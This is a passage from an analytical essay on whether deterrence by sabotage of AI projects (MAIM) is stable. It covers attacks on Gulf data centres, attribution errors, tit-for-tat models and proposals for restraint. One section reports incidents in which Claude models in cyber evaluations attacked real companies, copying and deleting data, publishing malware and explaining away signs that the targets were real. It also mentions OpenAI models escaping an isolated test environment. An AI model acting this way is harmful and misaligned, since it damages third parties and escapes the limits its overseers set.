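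Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre that OpenAI and other American companies are helping to build in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the data centre's location, which was not publicly known.

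On 21 July, Iran said it had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's site in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the claim was unconfirmed and that Iran called the attack retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power station under construction. Two weeks later, Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, reported the attack as fact. It counted at least five attacks on data centres in the region by Iran and the United States, including an American attack on an Iranian data centre.

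Iran said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the American military, which runs some of its computing on AWS, including intelligence work that uses Anthropic's model Claude. Iran also had an economic motive, since the Gulf states have staked much of their future on AI, and drones are a cheap way to threaten that investment. It was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the two sides were already at war, so the attacks don't show that states would use missiles against AI projects in peacetime.

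They do weaken one of the barriers to escalation. Delaney observed in 2025 that missile strikes on civilian AI projects were far outside the accepted rules, but both sides in this war have now attacked data centres. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, expects such attacks to become more common as AI grows more important. An attack on an American company's data centre in Bahrain harms American interests without hitting American soil, and an attacker might regard it as an intermediate step between covert sabotage and a strike on the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

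In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had nevertheless been able to resume work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. An AI developer could likewise protect a model by keeping copies in several places, but replacing the chips would be much harder.

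The Emirates had planned to build one enormous AI campus, with Stargate UAE as its first phase. According to officials and executives in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the later phases will probably be a network of sites across the country. The government is considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned. Hendrycks and Khoja relied on data centres being hard to bury. If a wealthy state will try to bury them after one war, the vulnerability that makes both sabotage and MAIM possible may not last.

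### What analysts advise, and how it sounds in China

CNAS's report recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. These recommendations fit the incentives fairly well, because theft becomes more valuable once a rival has a finished system to steal. Stokes said at an online event in September that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an intervention.

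The report combines this with diplomacy. It recommends a channel to China for discussing AI, including AGI, and notes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to set one up. Rendall and colleagues would instead emphasize AI safety and not provoking a race, since China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

Critics of the CNAS report concentrated on military strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, warned that bombing Chinese data centres would risk war between two nuclear powers, and called it extremely reckless to attack them over how China might use them in future. This is a strong objection to military strikes, the most escalatory option, but a weaker one to theft or a deniable cyberattack, which Stokes also discusses.

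Guancha's article shows how such planning can look in China. Its headline says an American think tank is proposing military strikes on Chinese data centres, although the think tank formally recommends only an exercise. Guancha accuses Stokes of using a technology that doesn't yet exist as an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure, and insists that technological competition is no reason for war. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not American policy but says discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere.

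This commentary comes from a news site and is not evidence of whether China's intelligence services would sabotage American projects. But it suggests that MAIM's supporters will struggle to present threats against AI projects as self-defence. If China is not yet racing for AGI, its leaders could see American preparations to stop it as a plan to hold back Chinese technology in general, and might then have more reason to prepare the same kind of attack.

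## How could accidents and false blame turn sabotage into a spiral?

A government that expects sabotage has to judge whether each unexplained failure in its AI projects was an accident or an attack. If it blames its rival for an accident and hits back, the rival sees an unprovoked attack and may retaliate in turn. Game theorists use the term "noise" for errors in acting or observing, and these errors can start a spiral of retaliation even if neither side initially meant to attack.

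### How often large training runs fail

Large training runs often break down without sabotage. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing).

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give newer figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Hardware caused most of the 678 interruptions they classified in training on about 32,000 GPUs. On 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

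Engineers can explain nearly all of these failures; only 7 of the 678 (1%) fell into the "unknown" category. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test its diagnostic software, the software identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

The hardest cases involve silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting a fault. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from this and other numerical problems to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how the same symptom can come from faulty equipment or a programming mistake.

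Low-level sabotage could have the same effects as these faults. Diagnostic software can identify the machine that failed, but a worried government would want to know whether somebody had tampered with it. Meta's engineers were looking for faults rather than sabotage, so their categories don't show whether any failure was deliberate. Still, they found an ordinary explanation so often that a developer with good diagnostics should have few unexplained failures to blame on a foreign state.

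### AI agents that break in by mistake

Accidents can also look like attacks when an AI system breaks into someone's computers by mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

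Anthropic had complete transcripts of what its models did, but still took a long time to work out what had happened. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that it discovered in August. In July, it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had instead concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

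Suppose one of the victims had been a Chinese AI laboratory. Its investigators would have found an American company's model inside their systems, but they would have had no access to the transcripts. They would also have known that people use the same models for deliberate attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hostile operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the January accident. The investigators therefore could not have determined from Claude's presence whether this was an accident or an attack.

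Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had also disclosed an accident a few days earlier, in which several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Because both companies went public, their accidents were less likely to be mistaken for deliberate attacks. A military or intelligence agency testing similar models might not disclose such an accident.

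### Misreading a rival's progress

Under MAIM, a state also has to judge whether its rival's project is dangerous enough to sabotage. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress may come from better algorithms. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected.
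- Progress may come in bursts that are over before intelligence agencies understand them.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may be doing the work.
- The spying needed to follow all this can itself provoke a rival, especially since the same spies could steal the technology.

States also have a reason to understate their progress so as to avoid sabotage, and a rival that knows this may not believe even an honest report.

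Arnold describes a false alarm in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States thinks China is surging ahead. The United States would then see its sabotage as defensive, while China would see it as unprovoked. A state that made the opposite mistake and missed a real breakthrough could lose its independence, so Arnold expects frightened governments to lean towards attacking. Each side might also attack because it expects the other to do so.

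The example is hypothetical, and the high stakes matter less for a small act of sabotage than for a missile strike. But a government needs less evidence to justify a small act, so poor information probably leads to more mistakes with minor sabotage than with major attacks.

### When does a suspicious fault look like sabotage?

Blaming a rival is more plausible if the rival really does attack often. Suppose an AI project has 400 innocent faults, roughly as many as Llama 3 had in 54 days, and investigators find 1% of them, or four, suspicious. Suppose also that half of real acts of sabotage look suspicious and the rest pass for ordinary faults.

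By Bayes' rule, the chance that a suspicious fault is sabotage equals the number of suspicious acts of sabotage divided by the total number of suspicious faults:

| Real acts of sabotage | Suspicious acts of sabotage | Suspicious accidents | Chance that a suspicious fault is sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4/8 = 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 10/14 = 71% |

Every row has the same four accidents. A government that retaliates when it is more than 50% sure its rival caused an incident would not retaliate for any of them if there were only two real attacks, but would blame its rival for all four if there were twenty. Frequent sabotage therefore makes the rival look responsible for accidents too.

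Investigators don't know the true number of attacks, so they have to estimate it. If they assume twenty when there have been only two, they will think each suspicious fault has a 71% chance of being sabotage when the real figure is 20%. They would also expect to find fourteen suspicious faults but find only five, which should make them doubt their estimate. But they might decide instead that the saboteurs have become better at hiding.

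If the government then retaliates for all five, it punishes its rival for four that the rival didn't cause. The rival may respond to what it sees as unprovoked attacks with sabotage of its own, which would raise the true number of attacks towards the number the government had wrongly assumed.

These figures are illustrative. If 3% of 400 innocent faults looked suspicious, there would be twelve false alarms. Even with twenty real attacks, the chance that a suspicious fault was sabotage would be 45%.

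In 1998, intruders got into American military computer networks while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the Defense Department at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iraq was an easy suspect because the United States and Iraq were already close to fighting. Iran made the opposite mistake with Stuxnet, blaming a foreign attack on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home.

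### Tit for tat with mistakes

We can study what happens after a false accusation with the usual model of how rivals respond to each other, a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat many times. Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, ran computer tournaments of this game in 1978 and 1979. Tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. For AI projects, cooperating means leaving the rival's project alone, and a hostile move means sabotaging it.

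Tit for tat works badly when states make mistakes. If one state sabotages the other by accident in round 1, the other retaliates in round 2, the first responds in round 3, and so on. Another mistake may end the retaliation or leave both states attacking in every round.

Let *c* be the chance that a state cooperates in a given round, and suppose each state does the opposite of what it intends 1% of the time. A state will cooperate in the next round if its rival has just cooperated and it makes no mistake, or if its rival has just attacked and it fails to retaliate by mistake:

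next *c* = 0.99*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*) = 0.01 + 0.98*c*.

In the long run, *c* stops changing, so *c* = 0.01 + 0.98*c*. This gives 0.02*c* = 0.01, or *c* = 50%. Two states that want peace and make a mistake only once in a hundred moves end up attacking each other half the time.

If the states start at peace, cooperation declines gradually, to about 75% of the time after 34 rounds and 57% after 100. If they make mistakes only 0.1% of the time, the decline is ten times slower but ends at the same level. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily rare mistakes have this effect on tit for tat, and that some unconditional generosity repairs it.

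Suppose that each state forgives a third of hostile moves by cooperating anyway. Its chance of intending to cooperate is now 1/3 + 2*c*/3, and with the same 1% of mistakes:

next *c* = 0.01 + 0.98(1/3 + 2*c*/3).

Setting next *c* equal to *c* gives 0.3467*c* = 0.3367, so the states cooperate about 97% of the time. Without forgiveness, the effects of a mistake last until another mistake interrupts them. With it, each hostile move has roughly a two-thirds chance of provoking another, so one mistake leads to about three hostile moves in total, counting the mistake itself. (If the errors are in observing the rival's moves, the figure is about 98%.)

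Forgiveness may still need to follow a period of strict retaliation. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* describes a simulation by the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which successful strategies multiplied. Players who always attacked took over unless the population included a few who played strict tit for tat. These retaliators reduced the number of attackers, and then a more forgiving strategy, generous tit for tat, replaced the retaliators. Generous tit for tat forgives one hostile move in three, the same proportion that Molander had found.

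### What forgiveness costs against a deliberate prober

Forgiveness gives a deliberate attacker a chance to escape punishment. In Axelrod's tournaments, each player scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both attacked. If only one attacked, the attacker scored 5 and the victim 0.

A state that attacks once therefore gains 2 points, scoring 5 instead of 3. If it then cooperates and its victim retaliates, it loses 3 points in the next round. When the victim forgives a third of attacks, the average loss is 2/3 × 3 = 2 points, so the attacker breaks even. If the victim forgives more often than that, the attacker gains on average.

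| Share of hostile moves forgiven | Share of moves that are cooperative, with 1% mistakes | Attacker's net gain from one probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | −1 point |
| 10% | 92% | −0.7 points |
| 33% | 97% | 0 |
| 50% | 98% | +0.5 points |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets out Molander's formula for the most forgiveness that is safe. It is the smaller of two limits, one for occasional attacks and one for an attacker that never stops. With Axelrod's scores these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the safe level is a third. (The encyclopedia's text gives 25%, but this doesn't match its formula.)

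Forgiveness leaves the victim worse off even at the safe level. Suppose a prober attacks every other round. If the victim plays strict tit for tat, both sides average 2.5 points a round. If the victim forgives a third of attacks, the prober averages 3, the same as if it never attacked, while the victim's average falls to about 2.2.

Predictable forgiveness is even worse. Tit for two tats, a strategy that retaliates only after two attacks in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament. It came twenty-fourth in the second because other players had learned to attack every other round and were never punished.

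Axelrod's scores also allow too much forgiveness for a race in which only the lead matters. Suppose a delay benefits the attacker by *d* and harms the victim by *d*, and the attacker loses *k* on each act of sabotage. Both of Molander's limits then equal *k*/*d*. If *k* is a tenth of *d*, a state can safely forgive at most one hostile move in ten. When *k* is small relative to *d*, states therefore have little room for the forgiveness that would stop accidents from turning into feuds.

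Besides forgiveness, contrition can also restore cooperation. A contrite player that attacks by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit for tat works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, but contrite tit for tat restores cooperation faster against players who have adapted.

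If an AI agent accidentally breaks into a foreign laboratory, its owner could help prevent a spiral by admitting the mistake and accepting a response without retaliating. This won't work when a government wrongly blames its rival for a chip failure, because the rival has no mistake to admit and sees the retaliation as the first attack.

A state might also judge its rival on a longer record. In a later tournament with a 10% chance of error on each move, tit for tat came sixth out of 21. Two of the strategies that finished ahead of it estimated how responsive their opponent had been over time, and tit for two tats also finished ahead of it.

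### Several suspects

Tit for tat has only two players, so each knows who must have attacked it, but a state that finds sabotage in its AI project may have several suspects. Baliga and colleagues modeled deterrence with one defender and any number of possible attackers.

At most one of the attackers gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which includes everything it knows about what happened. It can make three kinds of error:

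- a false alarm, when it sees an attack that never took place
- a detection failure, when it misses a real attack
- misidentification, when it blames the wrong attacker.

The defender gains by retaliating against the attacker but loses by retaliating against an innocent state, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt. An attacker strikes if its gain outweighs the extra retaliation it expects as a result. A state that often takes the blame for others' attacks therefore has less to lose by carrying out its own, because it already faces some retaliation without attacking.

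This links the attackers indirectly. Suppose that evidence pointing to Russia appears after 60% of Russian attacks on American AI projects and 20% of Chinese ones. If the two countries attack equally often, Russia is 75% likely to be guilty when that evidence appears. If China starts attacking three times as often, Russia is only 50% likely to be guilty given the same evidence. An American government that wants to be 70% sure before retaliating will then stop retaliating against Russia, so Russia can attack more freely. The additional Russian attacks then make China less suspect.

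An aggressive state therefore helps other states hide their attacks, even if they never coordinate. Some states exploit this through false-flag attacks. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence made its cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate states that are already aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify.

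But this process does not run out of control. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning one pattern of behaviour in which nobody wants to change course. How guilty a suspect looks depends on how often it attacks compared with the others. If all of them attack twice as often, none looks more innocent, and all may look guiltier because false alarms now make up a smaller share of the incidents. In the Bayesian example too, frequent sabotage makes retaliation more likely, which discourages some of the sabotage.

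### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence. In their example, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran, the defender, retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is guilty.

At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and identifies the rest as probably Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, while another third look Israeli and the rest are unmistakably Saudi. In equilibrium, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that Israel did it, which is just enough for it to retaliate.

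Now suppose that Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is no longer good evidence against Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because a third of Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran can no longer be sure enough that an attack that looks Israeli came from Israel. It stops retaliating for those attacks too, even though it now detects every Israeli attack, and Israel also begins to attack at every opportunity.

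Better evidence can make an attack more likely even when there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators learn that only North Korea uses a certain piece of computer code. If they find the code after an attack, they can be certain North Korea is responsible. But if they don't find it, they become less sure of North Korea's guilt in an attack they would previously have blamed on it. In the numerical version of this example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%.

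Other improvements always help in the model, including fewer false alarms and better detection that doesn't make attackers harder to tell apart. So the danger is in detecting more incidents without learning who caused them. A government that starts searching its AI projects for sabotage could easily end up doing this, since many of the incidents it finds will be ambiguous.

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence. Adding a milder option can weaken it, because the defender will be tempted to use that option when it is unsure who is guilty. By this logic, a state that can answer sabotage with minor sabotage of its own may deter less than one that can only retaliate severely.

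However, the model ends once the defender retaliates, so it leaves out the risk that the other side hits back, which is the main reason to prefer a mild response. It can show why sabotage becomes more common, but not whether sabotage escalates.

### What if states simply absorb the attacks?

All of this assumes that victims retaliate, but states have often ignored low-level cyberattacks or responded mildly. Investigators traced two large intrusions, Titan Rain in the early 2000s and GhostNet in 2009, to computers in China. Titan Rain hit American networks directly, yet the American government seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate in both cases. Baliga and colleagues think a key reason was doubt about who was responsible, because other attackers could have relied on China's reputation to deflect blame.

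In the policy article *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise governments to accept that they can't answer every cyberattack. They warn that hitting back hard every time could punish the wrong state or escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

This is a serious objection to the idea that accidents will readily start a spiral. States that behave this way are far more forgiving than generous tit for tat. But that much forgiveness also encourages probing, so the likely result is frequent sabotage that seldom escalates, as Snyder's version of the paradox predicts.

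This restraint may not last, though. If governments hold back because they are unsure whom to blame, their restraint will weaken as they become surer. In the Bayesian example, a rise in sabotage from two acts to twenty turns a weak suspicion into a strong one. Governments also don't always hold back. In 2019, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force. Hamas was much weaker than Israel and had no nuclear weapons, so Israel had less to fear than the United States or China would have if one attacked the other.

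### What a spiral needs in order to climb

A feud continues only if each attack provokes at least one more on average. If a victim detects and correctly attributes half of all attacks and retaliates for 60% of those, each attack provokes an average of 0.3 responses. Chains of retaliation then die out quickly, averaging 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 attacks. At 0.9 responses per attack, the average is 10 attacks, and at 1 or more, a chain can go on indefinitely. A government that catches its rival once and then blames it for earlier faults might respond several times to a single attack.

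A feud can continue for years without becoming more severe. In tit for tat, each reply matches the attack in size, so accidents and false blame produce endless low-level sabotage but never a missile strike. The conflict escalates only if the replies grow. The West Point cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment were inclined to answer deniable attacks a little more severely, which is some evidence that replies might grow.

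Suppose each response is one rung higher than the act before it, and a conflict has to climb from rung 2 to rung 8 to become a disaster. This takes six responses in a row. If each act has a 30% chance of provoking a response, the chance of all six is 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. If each act has a 90% chance of provoking a response, the chance of all six is 53%.

The chance of a response probably rises with each rung, because more severe attacks are harder to mistake for accidents, harder to hide from the public and harder for a government to ignore. If the chance rises from 30% for the first response to 80% for the sixth, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance of reaching rung 8 is about 2%. With twenty incidents a year that could each start such a chain, the chance that at least one reaches rung 8 is about a third. So many incidents could pose a serious risk to a state even if nearly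 all of them die out.

The chance of retaliation may fall as a conflict escalates, because governments should become more reluctant to respond as nuclear war gets closer. If the chance falls far enough at any step, most chains of retaliation will stop there. Mutual vulnerability can limit escalation in this way, provided that both governments can tell how far the conflict has escalated.

This restraint would weaken near the end of an AI race. Tit for tat sustains cooperation only if both players care enough about later rounds, and a state that expects its rival to reach superintelligence in a few months may think there will be no later rounds. It would then have less time to investigate a suspicious fault and less to gain from forgiving it.

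## Can low-level sabotage be reduced without raising the danger at the top?

A government can try to deter small attacks by promising a severe response to any sabotage it traces, but it may then carry out that response after a false accusation.

Suppose, as before, that a covert act brings the attacker an average gain of 3 and that the victim traces 10% of such acts. If the victim's response is mild and inflicts a loss of 10, the attacker loses only 1 on average, so the sabotage continues. If the response is severe and inflicts a loss of 100, the average loss is 10, so the attacker should stop.

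Suppose an undeterred attacker would act twenty times a year, and the victim wrongly blames the attacker for one accident every two years. Suppose also that a mild response has a 0.1% chance of leading to nuclear war and a severe one has a 5% chance.

| Policy | Acts of sabotage a year | Justified responses a year | Mistaken responses a year | Yearly risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
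| Severe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

The severe policy ends the sabotage but makes nuclear war ten times as likely. It becomes the safer policy only if false accusations fall below about one every 25 years. They might fall somewhat if a government knows its rival has stopped attacking, because it would then have less reason to blame the rival for accidents.

### The price of NATO's trip wires

NATO accepted this bargain in Europe, most clearly in West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The roughly 12,000 American, British and French troops there could not have held the city against a Soviet attack. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it very hard for their governments to do nothing, so even a small attempt to seize the city might have started a large war. As a trip wire, the troops also left NATO much less choice about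 whether to resist, which matters because fear of escalation can paralyse the defender, as in the earlier payoff example.

But this also made minor disputes dangerous. In October 1961, East German border guards demanded to see the papers of an American diplomat on his way to the theatre in East Berlin. Within a week, American and Soviet tanks were facing each other at Checkpoint Charlie. They stayed for about sixteen hours, until Kennedy and Khrushchev arranged through a private channel for both sides to pull back.

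NATO's tactical nuclear weapons involved a similar trade-off. Placing them near the front made the threat to use them more believable, but also made it more likely that somebody would fire one without permission. In 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks made unauthorised use less likely and left the president's threat largely intact.

A trip-wire policy suits attacks that nobody could mistake for an accident, such as an armoured division crossing a border. In an AI project, a faulty chip can look like sabotage, so the same policy would produce far more false alarms.

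### MAIM's own measures

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes, among other measures to keep MAIM stable, that rivals agree on an escalation ladder so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a larger attack. This should make each act of sabotage less likely to cause a war. But if both governments agree that covert sabotage ranks well below a missile strike, a saboteur can also better predict the response. Exact red lines have the same drawback, since a rival then knows how far it can go. Both measures reduce the danger at the top of the ladder but probably make sabotage more common.

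Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to get better at disrupting AI projects through cyberattacks, so that they have less need for missiles. This too would lower the risk of open attack but increase sabotage. They see an advantage in the fact that some of these attacks leave few signs of intrusion, though attacks that are hard to detect make poor warnings.

Inspection is more promising. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. Inspectors could distinguish a data centre serving ordinary customers from one training a dangerous model, which would prevent some mistaken attacks, both small and large. A more speculative version would use AI inspectors that examine code on site and report only whether the project complies. States might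 also build joint off-switches to stop a project together without either attacking the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centres far from cities, as governments did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. That might make a missile strike less likely to lead to nuclear war, but it would also make the strike easier to order. Remote siting would do little to stop hackers, who can attack from anywhere.

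The last proposed measure is an understanding that states will not fortify their data centres. It is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. An agreement to leave AI projects vulnerable would preserve a rival's options short of a missile strike, but it would also keep sabotage easy.

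### What happens if projects become harder to sabotage?

Most developers would rather protect their projects. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why this could be dangerous under MAIM. A frontier project might use many AI systems to find and fix its own software flaws, and tighter physical security might keep saboteurs out. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

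A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training its most advanced model there. This mistake would be more likely if the rival had started to hide its work. Even imperfect protection against sabotage could make the situation unstable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that this could happen as soon as one worried rival could no longer do enough damage by milder means.

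The earlier illustration, which counted nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 and domination as a loss of 800, can show the effect of each kind of protection. In that illustration, sabotage halved the danger of domination at a 0.5% risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike ended the danger at a 10% risk. Suppose that when the project is protected against sabotage, sabotage removes only a tenth of the danger. Suppose also that when the project is spread over many sites, a missile strike only halves the danger and carries a 20% risk of nuclear war. Finally, suppose that remote siting cuts the risk of nuclear war from a strike to 5%.

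The rival's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the project is to lead to domination:

| Project | Leave it alone | Sabotage it | Launch a missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Below 1% | 1% to 24% | Above 24% |
| Remote site | Below 1% | 1% to 11% | Above 11% |
| Protected against sabotage only | Below 6% | 6% to 13% | Above 13% |
| Protected against sabotage and spread over many sites | Below 6% | 6% to 61% | Above 61% |

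Protecting only against sabotage has the effect that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. The rival has less reason to commit sabotage, but the danger it must see before it turns to missiles falls from 24% to 13%. Remote siting makes each strike safer but also makes strikes more attractive. A rival that sees a 15% danger would switch from sabotage, which carries a 0.5% risk of nuclear war, to a missile strike, which carries a 5% risk.

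Spreading the project out as well makes a missile strike unattractive over a much wider range. Sabotage is then the rival's best choice over most of that range, as the stability–instability paradox predicts, but each act accomplishes little.

The two kinds of protection would also arrive at different times. A developer might fix its software in months, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. A project could therefore spend years protected against sabotage but not against missiles, and a frightened rival would know when that period was due to end.

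This argument assumes that the rival would seriously consider firing missiles at a nuclear power. If it never would, better security simply reduces sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international agreements, with severe economic sanctions as one way to enforce them. They don't conclude that states should leave their projects exposed to sabotage. Nor do they reject deterrence outright, since an unrestrained race would carry its own risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater.

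Sanctions have an advantage over military punishment because a government can lift them if an accusation turns out to be false. If sanctions cost the attacker 100 but had only a 0.5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the severe policy in the first example would end the sabotage with a yearly risk of 0.25%, the same as the mild policy. Making sanctions cost that much is difficult because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. It has fewer painful sanctions left to threaten, and many of those would hurt its own economy.

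### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr, who thinks that MAIM gets the logic of nuclear deterrence backwards, proposes an alternative that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress.
- Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI projects and dangers.
- The United States would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.
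- The United States would make its AI infrastructure, and society in general, much better at withstanding attacks and accidents.

Resilience does the most to reduce low-level sabotage. Backups, spare capacity and better fault-finding reduce what an attacker gains, so the victim has less need to threaten severe punishment. In the first example, if these measures cut the average gain from 3 to below 1, even the mild response would deter the attacker, and accidents would become no more dangerous.

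The promise not to attack would work better against severe attacks than against low-level sabotage. Everyone would notice a missile strike, but a government could carry out covert sabotage and deny it. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and sees such promises as a base for further measures.

Two parts of the plan also conflict, because Mazarr wants each side to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but his methods for resilience include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure. If both countries hid their data centres, each would know less about the other and might overestimate the danger. The plan works best if, as Mazarr expects, AI progress is gradual enough that neither side fears sudden defeat, though he acknowledges that a single decisive threshold could change this. A frightened rival that could no longer sabotage a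 resilient project might then consider missiles, so the plan's safety depends on keeping the rival's fear low.

### Can a state prove that it will show restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. In its model, state A is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. A may be restrained or aggressive, and state B doesn't know which. A can first send a costly signal of restraint. B then either starts a preventive war or waits. If B waits, A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

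They compare four kinds of cost:

- A **sunk cost** is one that A pays immediately, whatever it does later.
- An **instalment cost** is one that A pays later, again whatever it does.
- **Tying hands** means that A pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation.
- A **reducible cost** is one that A pays at the start but recovers if it keeps its promise.

The main result is that the first two kinds of signal reassure nobody. Suppose each side would lose 200 in a preventive war, and an aggressive A would gain 500 from domination. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 200 to avoid the war, while an aggressive A would accept up to 700, because it would also gain the 500. Any signal with a sunk cost large enough to put off the aggressive state would put off the restrained one first, so B learns nothing from seeing A send it.

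The other two can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 500 here. Even an aggressive A would then prefer to keep its word, so B can trust the promise without knowing whether A is aggressive.

A penalty that large is hard to arrange. A bad reputation might not matter much to a country that dominated all the others. Patell and Guest therefore consider placing American chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Iran's attacks in the Gulf show that chips abroad can also be exposed to other people's wars. Another idea is to build weapons that physically can't strike first. The locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Patell and Guest say these schemes are speculative and far outside current policy.

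The penalty must also restrain future governments. If it would not stop a more aggressive successor, B has to consider the chance that one takes power. When B would lose 800 from domination and 200 from war, it should wait only if that chance is at most 200/800, or 25%.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the real world, where rivals are unsure whether AI will bring such an advantage, who will get it and how they would use it. Modest reassurance could then be enough to keep a rival from starting a war. But in their model, B can only wait or go to war. If B can also commit sabotage, lowering its estimate of the danger from 30% to 20% would lead it to sabotage the unprotected project in the table above instead of striking it with missiles. That would be a great improvement, but it would not end low-level conflict.

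One of their proposals does apply directly to covert action. American presidents must normally notify Congress's intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but exceptions let them delay or limit the notice. Narrowing these exceptions would give more people a chance to object to sabotage. Rivals could see that the law had changed, but not whether presidents were following it.

### India and Pakistan's list of forbidden targets

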